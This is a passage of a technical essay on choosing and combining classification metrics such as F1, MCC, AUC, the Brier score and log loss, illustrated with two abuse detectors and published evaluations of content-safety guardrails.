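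David Hand and Peter Christen made a similar objection in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating record linkage algorithms* (2018), which Dyrland and colleagues cite on the biases of F1. Hand and Christen rewrite F1 as an ordinary weighted average:

F1 = w × recall + (1 − w) × precision, with w = positives / (positives + items flagged)

The weight on recall is 500 / 1,100 = 0.45 for A and 500 / 820 = 0.61 for B. Hand and Christen argue that the relative importance of precision and recall should come from the problem and the user, so it should not change with the method under test. This version of the objection depends partly on how F1 is written, since F1 is also a harmonic mean with equal weights for every detector. The implied r also changes from one detector to another, but it is the same however F1 is written.

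Piérard and colleagues offer a partial defence of F-beta. Their ranking scores assign an importance to each of the four outcomes, then divide the total importance of the correct outcomes by that of all outcomes. Accuracy gives all four outcomes equal importance. F1 gives a hit an importance of 1, each kind of error ½, and a correct rejection 0. Scores of this form satisfy a set of axioms for meaningful rankings, so F-beta is a legitimate way to order classifiers for someone who agrees with the importances it assigns. The same research group also found that F1 sometimes ranks a set of classifiers exactly as precision alone or recall alone would, so a developer who uses F1 to balance the two may get a ranking that reflects only one of them.

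The axioms of Piérard and colleagues require a ranking to be consistent, while those of Dyrland and colleagues require it to always agree with the total cost summed item by item. F-beta meets the first requirement but not the second. Someone who bears the consequences of the errors has more reason to care about the second.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

MCC contains the same information as informedness, plus an adjustment for how many items the classifier flags. The top of its formula, hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses, equals positives × negatives × informedness. Dividing by the square root on the bottom gives:

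MCC = informedness × √(prevalence × (1 − prevalence) / (q × (1 − q)))

Here q is the share of items the classifier flags. Prevalence is the same for every classifier on a test set, so only q can change the order.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Informedness | 0.779 | 0.598 |
| Share flagged, q | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| Square-root factor | 0.918 | 1.238 |
| MCC | 0.715 | 0.740 |

Informedness puts A well ahead. B flags fewer messages, which raises its factor by enough to reverse the order.

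In general, the factor is smallest when a classifier flags half of the items and grows as q approaches 0 or 1. Ferrer gives an example with a balanced set of 1,000 items. One system has 250 false alarms and no misses, another has 250 misses and no false alarms, and both have an MCC of 0.58. A third system, with 125 errors of each kind, has an MCC of 0.50, although all three make 250 errors and have the same informedness. Flipping a coin for each item to decide which of the first two systems to follow would, on average, give the third system's results. If two systems have the same expected cost, choosing between them at random can't raise that cost, but it lowers MCC.

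Ferrer concludes that MCC behaves almost like informedness with an unjustified preference for lopsided decisions. That preference is arguably justified when a class is rare. If 5% of messages are abusive, a detector that flags few messages has few false alarms for each hit, and this precision matters to moderators who must read every flagged message. But a platform that wants fewer false alarms can state a lower r directly, which also makes the preference visible to others.

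Davide Chicco and Giuseppe Jurman have made the best-known case for MCC. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (Itaya, Tamura and colleagues, 2024) summarises their argument that MCC is the most informative single metric in most situations because it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, and that a high value guarantees high values on the other common metrics. The algebra supports this guarantee. A positive MCC is the geometric mean of informedness and markedness. Markedness is precision plus the share of passed items that are truly negative, minus 1. Neither informedness nor markedness can exceed 1, so an MCC of 0.9 means that both are at least 0.81. Recall, specificity, precision and the share of passed items that are truly negative must then also be at least 0.81.

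Unlike the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), other metrics can be high even when a classifier has a serious weakness. At a prevalence of 1%, a detector with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 has a balanced accuracy of 0.95, but 84% of its flags are wrong. Its MCC is 0.38. MCC is therefore useful for confirming that a classifier has no serious weakness, but this is little help in choosing between two imperfect classifiers. Ferrer also points out that the comparison used to argue for MCC did not include expected cost.

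The implied cost ratio of MCC also varies from one classifier to another. Changing the counts for A and B slightly shows that a miss lowers MCC by as much as about 2.0 false alarms near A and 1.1 near B. The following table compares it with the other metrics:

| Metric | Implied r near A | Implied r near B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-beta with beta = 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | B |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | B |
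| F1 | 1.75 | 1.73 | B |
| MCC | 2.0 | 1.1 | B |
| F-beta with beta = 2 | 5.5 | 6.7 | A |
| Balanced accuracy, informedness | 19 | 19 | A |

No one on the platform supplied any of these numbers. F-beta with a beta of 2 is the closest metric to the example value of r = 10, which makes A the better choice.

### AUC and the distribution of scores

AUC combines performance at many thresholds, so it has no single implied r. Hand objects to how it weights those thresholds.

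Hand starts from a developer who doesn't know r in advance but will choose the best threshold once it is known. Let c be 1 / (1 + r), which is the best threshold for a calibrated detector. Dividing the expected cost by 1 + r puts all cost ratios on one scale, where a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c:

loss at c = c × share of items that are false alarms + (1 − c) × share of items that are misses

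The developer can summarise a detector by averaging this loss over the possible values of c, which requires a weight for each value. Hand proves that if the weights follow the detector's own distribution of scores, the result is:

average loss = 2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − AUC)

Ranking detectors by AUC is the same as ranking them by their average loss over a range of cost ratios, with weights that depend on each detector's scores. If a calibrated detector gives most messages a score near 0.02, most of the weight falls on cost ratios near 49. For one with many scores near 0.2, much of it falls on ratios near 4. Hand likens this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers. How bad a miss is should depend on the problem and be the same for every detector.

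There is also an older and simpler difficulty. Two ROC curves can cross, and the detector with the larger area may be worse at nearly every threshold that people would use. Hand cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets in which a single classifier was best at every threshold on only one. If r is known, Dyrland and colleagues note, only one point on each curve matters, the point where its slope is:

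slope = (1 − prevalence) / (r × prevalence)

With a prevalence of 5% and r = 10, the slope is 1.9. Raising the false-positive rate slightly from that point is worthwhile only if recall rises by more than 1.9 times as much. The rest of the curve adds to the area but doesn't affect the cost.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every detector. The default weights are proportional to c × (1 − c), so they are highest at c = 0.5 and fall to 0 at both ends. The measure rescales the average loss so that 1 is perfect and 0 means the scores carry no information about the class. Hand suggests different weights for people who know which error is worse. If misses are worse, these weights peak at c = 0.25, or r = 3. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) later proposed a new default in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*.

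Using the same weights for everyone fixes the inconsistency, but the weights can still be wrong for a given problem. If the platform believes that r lies between 3 and 30, for example, the original default fits poorly because it puts only about 15% of its weight in that range.

In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri reply to Hand by dropping the assumption that developers always choose the best threshold for the costs. They show that if the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen item, and the costs come from the same distribution for every detector, expected loss falls linearly as AUC rises. In *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) extend this approach to other metrics, including accuracy and the Brier score, and relate each to a way of choosing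 thresholds.

Both results are correct, so the question is how people will set the threshold. A randomly chosen item is a poor model of a platform that sets its threshold from stated costs, but a better model of one with a quota. Hand gives the relevant formula for screening programmes that select some share of a population for further checks. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely:

average recall = prevalence / 2 + (1 − prevalence) × AUC

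On a given test set, AUC and average recall therefore rank detectors in the same order. This makes AUC a sensible choice when only the ranking matters and nobody knows how many items people will be able to act on.

If the quota is known, AUC is unnecessary. Suppose moderators will check exactly 400 of the 10,000 messages. Each extra hit removes one miss and one false alarm, so the detector with the most hits has the best recall, precision and F1, and the lowest expected cost at any r. Flores and colleagues prove that for a fixed quota, precision, recall and net benefit all give the same ranking.

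*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* adds that, for systems that output decisions, AUC doesn't measure how well the threshold was chosen. A detector can have an excellent AUC and still perform badly because its developers set the threshold at 0.5 when it should have been 0.09.

### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a positive item and 0 for a negative one. Lower scores are better. The Brier score also involves an assumption about costs, because it is an average of the loss that Hand used, with equal weight on all values of c from 0 to 1.

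A single message shows why. Suppose a detector gives a harmless message a probability of 0.3. The platform flags it whenever c is 0.3 or less, and each such flag costs c. Averaged over all values of c, the loss is 0.3² / 2 = 0.045. If the message is abusive, the platform wrongly passes it whenever c is above 0.3, at a cost of 1 − c, and the average loss is 0.7² / 2 = 0.245. Both are half of the squared error, so for the whole test set:

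Brier score = 2 × average loss over all c from 0 to 1

Unlike AUC, the Brier score uses the same weights for every detector. These weights are uniform over c, but not over r. Half of the weight goes to cases where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and about 22% goes to the range from r = 3 to r = 30. Hand considered uniform weights for the H measure and found them unappealing, because extreme cost ratios count as much as moderate ones.

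Log loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the true class). Flores and colleagues describe it as the same kind of average with different weights:

log loss = ∫ (loss at c) / (c × (1 − c)) dc, from 0 to 1

Log loss spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of r, so the range from 1 to 10 counts as much as the range from 10 to 100. This makes it much more sensitive to confident mistakes than squared error is. If the predicted probability of abuse for an abusive message drops from 0.1 to 0.001, the squared error rises from 0.81 to 0.998, but the log loss triples from 2.3 to 6.9. This sensitivity is appropriate if some misses could be extremely costly, but excessive if r could not plausibly be that high.

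*Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* treats log loss, squared error and the error count used in accuracy as one family, in which each measure corresponds to a different distribution of uncertain costs. Log loss puts the most weight at the extremes, squared error spreads its weight evenly, and the error count puts all its weight at r = 1. The default H measure lies between squared error and the error count.

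Medical statisticians have criticised the Brier score for including thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores and colleagues respond with a version that covers only a plausible range of c, from a to b. To calculate it, one moves every probability below a up to a and every probability above b down to b, a step called clipping:

average loss from a to b = (squared error of clipped probabilities − squared error of clipped outcomes) / (2 × (b − a))

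The second term is the squared error that remains when every prediction is perfect, because clipping still moves 0 to a and 1 to b. (The printed theorem leaves out the 2, which doesn't change any ranking.) For r between 3 and 30, a is 0.032 and b is 0.25. Scores of 0.6 and 0.9 then count the same, because the platform would flag a message with either score at every cost ratio in the range.

Flores and colleagues tested this on models that predict the risk of breast cancer. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a risk threshold of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, depending on the guideline. These thresholds correspond to cost ratios from about 59 down to about 32. One of the four models used a 2% threshold during training.

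| Measure (lower is better) | Other three models | Model trained for 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.155 to 0.156 | 0.193 |
| Brier score, 1.66% to 3% only | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Log loss, 1.66% to 3% only | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The specially trained model was the worst over all thresholds but the best over the range that doctors would use. This result comes from one dataset. Flores and colleagues found that the order held when they changed the bounds of the range moderately, but the model becomes the worst again as the range widens towards 0 to 100%.

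How the weights are distributed still matters within a bounded range. Between r = 3 and r = 30, the bounded Brier score gives 38% of its weight to ratios from 3 to 5, and 27% to ratios from 10 to 30. For the bounded log loss, the figures are 22% and 48%. A platform that believes r could be anywhere from 3 to 30, and thinks in terms of multiples, should prefer the bounded log loss. Both metrics also need scores that are probabilities, and they penalise poor calibration within the range. This helps if the platform will use the probabilities as they are, but a good detector that only needs recalibrating can score badly.

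### Standard metrics when costs are unknown

People often choose a standard metric because they have no cost estimates to use. Dyrland and colleagues justify using accuracy in one such case, where someone is equally uncertain about the value of decisions on both classes. The average of all the possible cost matrices is then equivalent to one with r = 1, so accuracy is the right metric.

But ignorance is rarely complete and symmetric. Someone who runs an abuse detector usually has an opinion on whether a miss is worse than a false alarm, even if they can't say by how much. A rough range for r can be enough to settle the choice, as with A and B.

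When a system's future uses will have different error costs, *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* recommends that the system output probabilities, so that each user can apply their own costs, and that developers evaluate those probabilities with the Brier score or log loss. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Ferrer and Ramos, in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that proper scoring rules suit this task better than calibration metrics, which they recommend only for diagnosing problems during development.

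Organisers of public benchmarks face a similar problem, as Piérard and colleagues point out, because they don't know what their readers will use the classifiers for. A default metric is still useful to them. Hand considers it a merit of AUC that it needs no input from the user, so different researchers get the same result from the same data, and he recommends that even people with their own cost distribution report the default H measure. But the costs a default metric implies may be far from those of any particular reader. If the organisers also publish the four counts for each classifier, readers can calculate the expected cost at their own r.

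## Choosing which metrics to report together

A single metric weights the types of error the same way for every reader, so an evaluation that other people will use needs several metrics. Choosing them is difficult because some add new information while others only repeat what is already in the four confusion-matrix counts.

### What evaluators report in practice

For many years, researchers normally reported one metric per benchmark. In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) examined 2,298 benchmark datasets in Papers with Code, a public database of machine learning results. About 77% of the datasets had one metric, 14% had two and 6% had three. Accuracy was the most common metric. It was listed for 38% of the datasets, and 83% of those had no other metric. An F-beta score with a beta other than 1 appeared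 only once. The database covered images and other data as well as text, and contributors entered many of the results by hand, so some papers may have reported metrics that the database lacks.

Metric names were also inconsistent, with 63 variations for F1 alone. A companion study of language tasks, *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2022), advises researchers to name the exact variant of a metric, state which kind of mean they used and give the formula.

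Flores and colleagues surveyed conference papers from 2024, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to identify those with binary classifiers and list their metrics. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of these papers at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning for health, AUC appeared in 78.8% and accuracy in 33.6%. Fewer than 15% of papers used measures of probability quality such as the Brier score or log loss.

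The researchers found the same general pattern with a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and checked a handful of papers by hand. The results for accuracy and AUC held up well. The figure for probability measures may be too low, because the list of metric names that Haiku could use in its summaries included cross-entropy and mean squared error but not the Brier score.

Few evaluators explain their choice. Among the 42 SemEval overview papers that Opitz read, about five had a sensible argument for the metric, six had a weak one, and 31 had none or a stock phrase such as "As is standard". (The printed share for the first group is 10.9%, but the shares only add up to 100% if it is 11.9%.)

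Class imbalance is a reason to avoid accuracy, but it is a typical weak argument for choosing a particular metric in its place. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier for Chinese text, uses F1 as its core metric partly because accuracy can mislead on imbalanced data. That reason supports balanced accuracy or MCC just as well.

The choice can decide who wins. Opitz re-ranked 37 systems from a 2017 SemEval contest on labelling tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organisers had ranked them by macro recall, which produced a tie for first place. Four of the top systems scored as follows:

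| Official rank | Macro recall | Accuracy | MCC | Lowest recall for any class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tied) | 0.681 | 0.651 | 0.480 | 0.512 |
| 1 (tied) | 0.681 | 0.658 | 0.492 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 0.676 | 0.661 | 0.481 | 0.560 |
| 5 | 0.669 | 0.664 | 0.470 | 0.640 |

The fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy of the top eight and did almost equally well on all three classes. Someone who can't predict the mix of tweets might reasonably prefer it to both winners. When there is no strong case for one metric, Opitz suggests that organisers choose a set of well-motivated metrics and name several best systems.

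### Two questions that narrow the choice

Flores and colleagues choose metrics by asking two questions about how people will use the classifier. One is whether the developers already know the threshold, and therefore the cost ratio, when they choose a model. The other is whether each decision is independent or a quota limits the number of flags.

| | Independent decisions | Quota on flags |
|---|---|---|
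| Threshold known | Expected cost or net benefit at that cost ratio | Precision or recall among the flagged items |
| Threshold uncertain | Brier score or log loss, preferably over a plausible range of costs | AUC, or the area under the precision-recall curve |

The example platform would report expected cost if r is fixed at 10, the bounded log loss if r is only known to lie between 3 and 30, the number of hits if moderators will check exactly 400 messages, and AUC if the quota is undecided.

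Flores and colleagues argue that most real uses involve independent decisions and uncertain thresholds, so the rare use of the Brier score and log loss shows a mismatch between how classifiers are evaluated and how they are used. Their survey supports this only indirectly, because it counted the metrics in papers and did not examine how the classifiers were later used. The two questions are useful even if the claim is wrong.

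### A minimum report

The two questions identify a primary metric. Readers with different costs or different data need more than that. A reasonable minimum for a two-class classifier is:

| Item | Example for detector A | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The four counts | 400 hits, 100 misses, 200 false alarms, 9,300 correct rejections | Readers can calculate any metric based on decisions |
| Prevalence | 5% in the test, 1% expected in use | Readers can adjust precision and cost to their own data |
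| Precision and recall for each class | Abusive: 0.667 and 0.80. Harmless: 0.989 and 0.979 | Shows which class has the errors |
| Normalised expected cost | 0.33 at r = 3, 0.24 at r = 10, 0.34 at r = 30 | Compares the detector with having none |
| A measure of probability quality | Log loss for r from 3 to 30 | Helps readers who will set their own thresholds |
| Recall at the highest tolerable false-positive rate | Recall when A flags 1% of harmless messages | Compares detectors at an equal burden on harmless senders |
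| Results by subgroup | Recall in each language | Reveals failures that the average hides |
| Intervals | Recall of 0.80, plus or minus 0.035 | Shows how much could be chance |

At the 1% prevalence expected in use, A's precision would be about 0.28 instead of 0.67 if its error rates stayed the same.

A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline. A program that gave every message a probability of 0.05 would have a Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 on the platform's test set. Flores and colleagues describe a skill score that makes this adjustment:

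Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / (prevalence × (1 − prevalence))

A detector with a Brier score of 0.03 would have a skill score of 0.37, meaning its loss is 37% lower than the baseline's. A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector that does worse than the baseline has a negative score.

Some evaluators report AUC together with a separate calibration error. Flores and colleagues object that there is no principled way to trade one against the other. The Brier score and log loss measure both class separation and calibration, and researchers can split each score into these two parts by recalibrating the model's scores on the test data. The improvement from recalibration measures poor calibration, and the remaining loss depends on how well the model separates the classes. In a breast cancer example from Flores and colleagues, one model had a lower AUC than another (0.574 against 0.606)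 but a slightly better log loss (0.155 against 0.156), because its calibration was much better.

To report recall at a tolerable false-positive rate, such as 1%, the developers should choose the threshold on separate validation data and then report both rates on the test set. Choosing it on the test set would give them information that they won't have in use. With a threshold chosen on validation data, the false-positive rate on the test set may be 0.8% or 1.3% instead of exactly 1%, which is useful to know.

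Subgroup results matter because a small group has little effect on the overall score. Suppose 50 of the 500 abusive messages are in Spanish and A catches 25 of them. Its recall is 0.50 in Spanish and 0.83 in the other languages, but its overall recall is still 0.80. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* also recommends testing on data from a different collection, which can reveal that a model has learned a quirk of its original dataset.

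### How precise the figures are

A test set is a sample, so another 500 abusive messages would give a slightly different recall. The usual approximation for a 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / number of positives)

For A this is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.035, so the interval runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. The 9,500 harmless messages don't narrow it. Halving the margin would take 2,000 abusive messages, and at a prevalence of 5% that means labelling about 40,000 messages. The margin for the 50 Spanish messages is 14 points.

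Separate confidence intervals are a poor way to compare two detectors that ran on the same messages, because the detectors' scores differ only through the messages on which they disagree. If B is the same model as A with a higher threshold, the two disagree on 100 abusive messages and 180 harmless ones. B's lead of 0.004 on F1 has a 95% margin of about 0.033, so we can't tell from this test which detector has the higher F1. The break-even cost ratio of 1.8 has an interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.3, so A is still the better choice for a platform whose cost ratio r is at least 3, even allowing for sampling error.

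For metrics without a simple formula, evaluators can use the bootstrap. They draw 10,000 messages at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference between the detectors. They do this at least a thousand times and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results. If a few senders wrote many of the messages, it is better to draw senders than individual messages.

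### Why more metrics are not more evidence

On a test set with 500 positives and 9,500 negatives, recall and the false-positive rate determine all four confusion-matrix counts, so accuracy, precision, F1, balanced accuracy and MCC can all be calculated from these two rates.

Counting how many metrics favour each detector is therefore misleading. Accuracy, precision, F1 and MCC favour B, while recall, balanced accuracy and informedness favour A, so B leads four to three. This count can change without any new information about the detectors. Adding specificity, markedness and F-beta with a beta of 0.5 makes it seven to three for B, whereas adding F-beta with a beta of 2, the miss rate and the share of passed messages that are harmless instead makes it six to four for A.

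If one detector has both a higher recall and a lower false-positive rate than another, it will score better on all of these metrics, so their agreement counts as only one finding.

Blagec and colleagues cite an experiment on 30 datasets in which different metrics had very low correlations on imbalanced data. For two-class metrics based on the four counts, a low correlation only means that the formulas weight the same two numbers very differently, not that each metric captures something separate.

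In a two-class problem with known prevalence, two metrics can be enough to recover the whole confusion matrix. Opitz suggests accuracy and macro recall as a complementary pair. A reader can work out recall and the false-positive rate from them, unless the classes are equal in size, which makes the two metrics identical. Recovering the matrix takes more metrics when there are more classes, since a three-class matrix has six free numbers even when the class sizes are known. Once the reported metrics determine the matrix, new information has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's scores, results for subgroups or a second test set.

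### Naming the primary metric in advance

Having many metrics makes selective reporting easy. B's developers could publish accuracy, precision, F1 and MCC, and show their detector ahead on all four. A's developers could do the same with recall, balanced accuracy and informedness, and every figure would be correct. Whenever one detector has higher recall and the other has fewer false alarms, each wins on at least one metric, so a win on a metric chosen after the results are known is almost no evidence that a detector is better.

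The remedy is to name the primary metric before seeing any results. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* goes further and recommends choosing it before thinking about models or even datasets, and changing it later only for a very good reason. The plan should also fix the other choices that could change the outcome:

- the cost ratio or range of ratios
- the rule for setting the threshold
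- the test set and its prevalence
- the subgroups

For the platform, the plan could be "normalised expected cost at r = 10 and a prevalence of 1%, with the threshold chosen on the validation data". The other figures in the minimum report are then secondary. If the developers have a good reason to change the metric, they can report the results for both metrics and explain the change.

Choosing a metric in advance stops the results from influencing the choice, but the metric may still be a poor one. A team can commit to accuracy and still choose the wrong detector.

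### HELM's multi-metric design

The best-known early attempt to report many metrics systematically is HELM, a language model benchmark from Stanford. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models on tasks including sentiment analysis and toxic comment detection. They aimed to measure seven metrics on each of 16 core tasks: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They did so for 87.5% of the combinations of task and metric.

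HELM's categories mostly avoid the redundancy problem because they require different measurements. Calibration uses the model's probabilities, robustness involves altering the input (such as by adding typos), and efficiency depends on running time. A model's accuracy doesn't determine any of these. But HELM's accuracy column had one main metric per task, so it didn't show how a toxicity detector balanced misses against false alarms.

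Later versions of HELM split the evaluation across separate leaderboards. HELM Capabilities, which Stanford introduced in 2025, has five tasks with one main score each, while HELM Safety has its own tests. The separate leaderboards are easier to read than the original grid, but they no longer show all seven measures side by side for the same task.

### A content-safety evaluation

Guardrails are classifiers that flag harmful requests to a language model or harmful responses from it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, trained a guardrail for finance, medicine and law and compared it with existing ones on a test set of 2,275 items. Language models assigned the labels, and experts checked those for finance. The main results are F1 scores, but an appendix adds both error rates, calibration, and recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. The results for requests include:

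| Guardrail | F1 | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Recall at 1% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 86.2% | 91.3% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 3.2% | 24.7% | 67.0% | 78.2% |
| Aegis Defensive | 82.9% | 6.7% | 21.9% | 43.5% | 75.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.5% | 25.2% | 26.9% | 22.7% | 35.3% |
| Aegis Permissive | 70.5% | 1.3% | 47.5% | 46.0% | 75.6% |
| Llama Guard 1 | 59.3% | 1.4% | 58.8% | 37.8% | 71.4% |
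| ShieldGemma | 17.3% | 0.1% | 89.6% | 20.5% | 54.8% |

ExpGuard has fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than WildGuard, so it should score better on every metric based on those counts. F1 is misleading lower in the table, where Llama Guard 2 scores 16 points higher than Llama Guard 1 but catches only half as many harmful requests when both have a false-positive rate of 5%. Llama Guard 1 has a low F1 largely because its default threshold is too strict for this test. With a lower threshold, it would catch about as many harmful requests as Llama Guard 2 does by default, with a fifth of the false positives.

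The two Aegis models, one built to flag borderline content and the other to allow it, show the same effect. Their F1 scores differ by 12 points, but their recall is almost equal at the same false-positive rate.

The results for responses are less clear-cut. ExpGuard's F1 is 15.3 points higher than WildGuard's, a lead that Choi and colleagues mention in their abstract. The appendix puts it in a different light:

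| Metric for responses | ExpGuard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| False-positive rate | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Miss rate | 10.5% | 37.1% |
| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 86.6% | 82.0% |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 64.2% | 64.2% |

Much of ExpGuard's F1 lead comes from flagging more often. Its lead is 4.6 points at a false-positive rate of 5%, and it has no lead at 1%.

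The tie at 1% is only a rough result. The published percentages are consistent with 204 safe responses in finance, 187 in medicine and 124 in law. With those counts, a 1% limit allows only one or two false alarms in each field, so a couple of unusual responses could move the threshold far. Results also vary with training. ExpGuard's F1 for responses ranged from 91.4% to 93.3% across three training runs with different random seeds. Publishing the counts and intervals would have made the uncertainty from the small test set clear.

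The share of harmful responses matters even more. The same calculation suggests that about 57% of the responses in the test are harmful, far more than most services would see. With this mix and the default thresholds, ExpGuard has the lower cost for any r above about 0.2. If only 1% of live responses were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, ExpGuard would have the lower cost only for r above about 21. WildGuard would also overtake it on F1, with about 0.46 against 0.21.

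Evaluators can't always produce the full set of figures. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails and reported F1, recall and false-positive rates, but no metric based on scores. The researchers saw no clear evidence that the open models' probabilities were calibrated, and several commercial services, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, return a decision without a usable score. Customers of these services can only compare the settings on offer, so both the false-positive and false-negative rates are essential.

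A guardrail's balance of errors can also change from one test to another. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guardrails on requests, final responses and the reasoning that models write before responding. In its tests, the ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged safe text much more often than they missed harmful text. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, however, ShieldGemma missed about 90% of harmful requests and flagged almost no safe ones. The difference could come from the texts, the definition of harm or how each team turned the model's output into a decision. A platform should therefore measure both error rates on a sample of its own messages before relying on published ones.

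## Combining several metrics into one weighted score

A compound score is one number computed from several metrics by a stated formula and weights. Some decisions require a single number. A program that tries hundreds of thresholds or training settings needs one value to sort them by, and a contest needs one to rank its entrants. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* says that a single score also lets people compare models at a glance and helps readers from outside the field. If nobody needs a ranking or an automatic choice, it is usually better to keep the metrics separate.

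### Weighted sums and rescaling

The simplest compound score is a weighted sum. With a weight of w on recall, it is:

score = w × recall + (1 − w) × precision

A's recall is 0.20 higher than B's, and B's precision is 0.271 higher than A's. If w is the weight on recall and 1 − w is the weight on precision, the two weighted scores are equal when 0.20 × w = 0.271 × (1 − w), which gives a w of about 0.575. A scores higher only when w is above that value.

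Evaluators often rescale each metric first, so that one with a wide range doesn't dominate the sum. A common method sets the lowest score among the candidates to 0 and the highest to 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

With only two candidates, A gets 1 for recall and 0 for precision, and B gets the reverse. The switch then comes at a weight of exactly 0.5. At a weight of 0.55, rescaling changes the winner:

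| Scores at w = 0.55 | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.740 | 0.752 | B |
| Rescaled over A and B | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |

Rescaling makes A's 0.20 lead in recall count as much as B's 0.271 lead in precision. In effect, it multiplies the weight on recall by 1.35 relative to the weight on precision.

The result also depends on which other programs are in the comparison. At a weight of 0.45, B wins the rescaled comparison by 0.55 to 0.45. Adding a program that flags every message, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05, widens the ranges used for rescaling. A's score rises to 0.61 and B's stays at 0.55, so A now wins, even though nobody would use the added program. Fixed endpoints prevent this. For example, 0 could stand for the worst acceptable value of each metric and 1 for a perfect one, regardless of which programs are compared.

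A geometric mean multiplies the metrics instead of adding them:

score = recall^w × precision^(1 − w)

Changing a metric's unit, such as from seconds to milliseconds, can change a ranking by weighted sum but doesn't affect a ranking by geometric mean. SPEC, which has benchmarked computer hardware since 1988, used the geometric mean for processing speeds. On the example platform, the switch from B to A under the geometric mean comes at a weight of 0.54, so a weight chosen for one formula can't simply be reused in another.

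Equal weights on precision and recall can still count the two kinds of error unequally. At w = 0.5, one extra miss lowers the score as much as about 2.3 extra false alarms near A, but only as much as 0.75 near B. The same weights therefore make a miss count more than a false alarm for one detector and less for the other. With a weighted sum of recall and specificity, the implied cost ratio is the same for every detector on a single test set.

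### Choosing a beta

F-beta is a weighted harmonic mean, so choosing beta also sets a weight. A scores higher than B when beta is above about 1.02. Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues say in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* that practitioners rarely use the weighted version because it isn't obvious how to convert error costs into weights.

Setting beta to the square root of r makes the implied cost ratio too high. Beta² multiplies the misses in the formula for 1 − F-beta, but F-beta's credit for flagging raises the ratio further. For r = 10, beta is 3.16 and the implied ratio is 13 near A and about 17 near B. A ratio of exactly 10 requires a beta of 2.76 near A and 2.44 near B. A scores higher at all of these values, but in a closer comparison no single beta would represent the platform's costs for both detectors.

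### A cost written with precision and recall

Anyone who knows r can calculate a cost directly from precision and recall, without the four counts. It helps to work per positive item. The number of misses per positive item is 1 − recall. The number of hits per positive item is recall, and each hit comes with (1 − precision) / precision false alarms. Therefore:

cost per positive item = r × (1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision

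For A at r = 10, this is 10 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.4. The counts give the same result, since 100 misses and 200 false alarms cost 1,200 units, or 2.4 for each of the 500 abusive messages. For B, the result is 4.04. Multiplying both results by the 5% prevalence gives the earlier expected costs of 0.120 and 0.202 per message.

Marwah and colleagues propose the same formula under the name "cost score", as a replacement for F1. They trained a classifier on each of five security datasets, covering network intrusions, card fraud, phishing and software vulnerabilities. They then compared the threshold with the highest F1 to the threshold with the lowest cost score:

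| Cost ratio r | Average saving from using the cost score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | 44% to 86% |
| 1 | 6% | 0% to 17% |
| 10 | 33% | 10% to 53% |

The average saving over the ten cases with unequal costs is 49%. The savings would probably be somewhat smaller on new data, because the comparison seems to use the same validation data used to choose the thresholds. On that data, no other threshold can have a lower cost than the one chosen to minimize it.

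The largest reduction in cost, 86%, comes from the vulnerability data at r = 0.1 and also needs to be compared with a baseline. (The discussion of results gives the ratio as 10, but the table of results shows 0.1.) The cost per positive item fell from 0.597 to 0.084, but flagging nothing would have cost 0.1. Most of the reduction came from flagging almost nothing with a detector whose original cost was about six times that baseline. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge that the value of their score means little by itself. Dividing it by the smaller of r and negatives / positives turns it into the normalised expected cost.

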